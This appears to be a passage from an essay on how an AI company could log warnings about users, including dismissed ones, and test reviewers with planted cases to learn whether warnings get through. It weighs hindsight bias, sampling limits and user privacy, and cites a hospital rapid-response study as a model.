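To test whether warnings get through, the company needs records of warnings that were not followed by disaster. Pearl Harbor, Columbia and Tumbler Ridge are famous because they ended badly. Suppose Keller sets aside 100 warnings, each with a 2% chance of being real, and two of them turn out to be about real attacks. An inquiry would find that she ignored a true warning both times, but would leave out the other 98, which she was right to set aside.

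The EPOCH protocol identifies the same gap in hospital research. Nobody knows how many patients in MERIT met the criteria for an emergency call and came to no harm, so nobody can say how many needless calls staff would have made if they had always followed the criteria. Studying disasters can't show how often leaders are wrong to reject a warning, but it can still show how a warning got lost. An unread inbox, for example, is a fault whether the message in it is true or false.

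A log of all warnings, including dismissed ones, would help test whether warnings get through. Each entry should record the original wording, the estimate, the owner, the decision and the reason for it before anyone knows the outcome. Somebody should then add what happened after fixed periods, perhaps 30 days and a year. *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* (Sørensen and Petersen, 2015) reports a similar exercise at a Copenhagen hospital, which followed up calls to its emergency team after 24 hours. Of 308 calls in 36 weeks, the study excluded 55 because doctors had already limited the patient's treatment. It classed 66% of the rest as having good outcomes. Because the study included patients who stayed on the ward as well as those who went to intensive care or died, the hospital could see what a typical call led to.

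A log at an AI company would improve on the rough guess behind the 2%. It would also let an investigator compare a warning that came true with others that had looked just as serious at the time, which limits hindsight bias more than any instruction could.

The log would be much less useful for finding misses. In the earlier example with 10,000 flagged accounts, reviewers dismissed about 9,800, including one that belonged to an attacker. If the company re-examined a random 300 of these, it would have only a 3% chance of including that account. Planted cases are better for measuring misses, because the company knows how many there are. If reviewers escalate 16 out of 20, the company can estimate that they catch about 80% of such cases, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Real attackers may also be harder to recognise than invented ones.

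Keeping the log reduces the privacy of the users in it, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The company can store the five students' names separately, restrict who may look them up and delete them after a set time, while keeping the estimate, the decision and the result. It should also expect the log to be incomplete, since a reviewer who decides that a conversation isn't worth mentioning won't log it.
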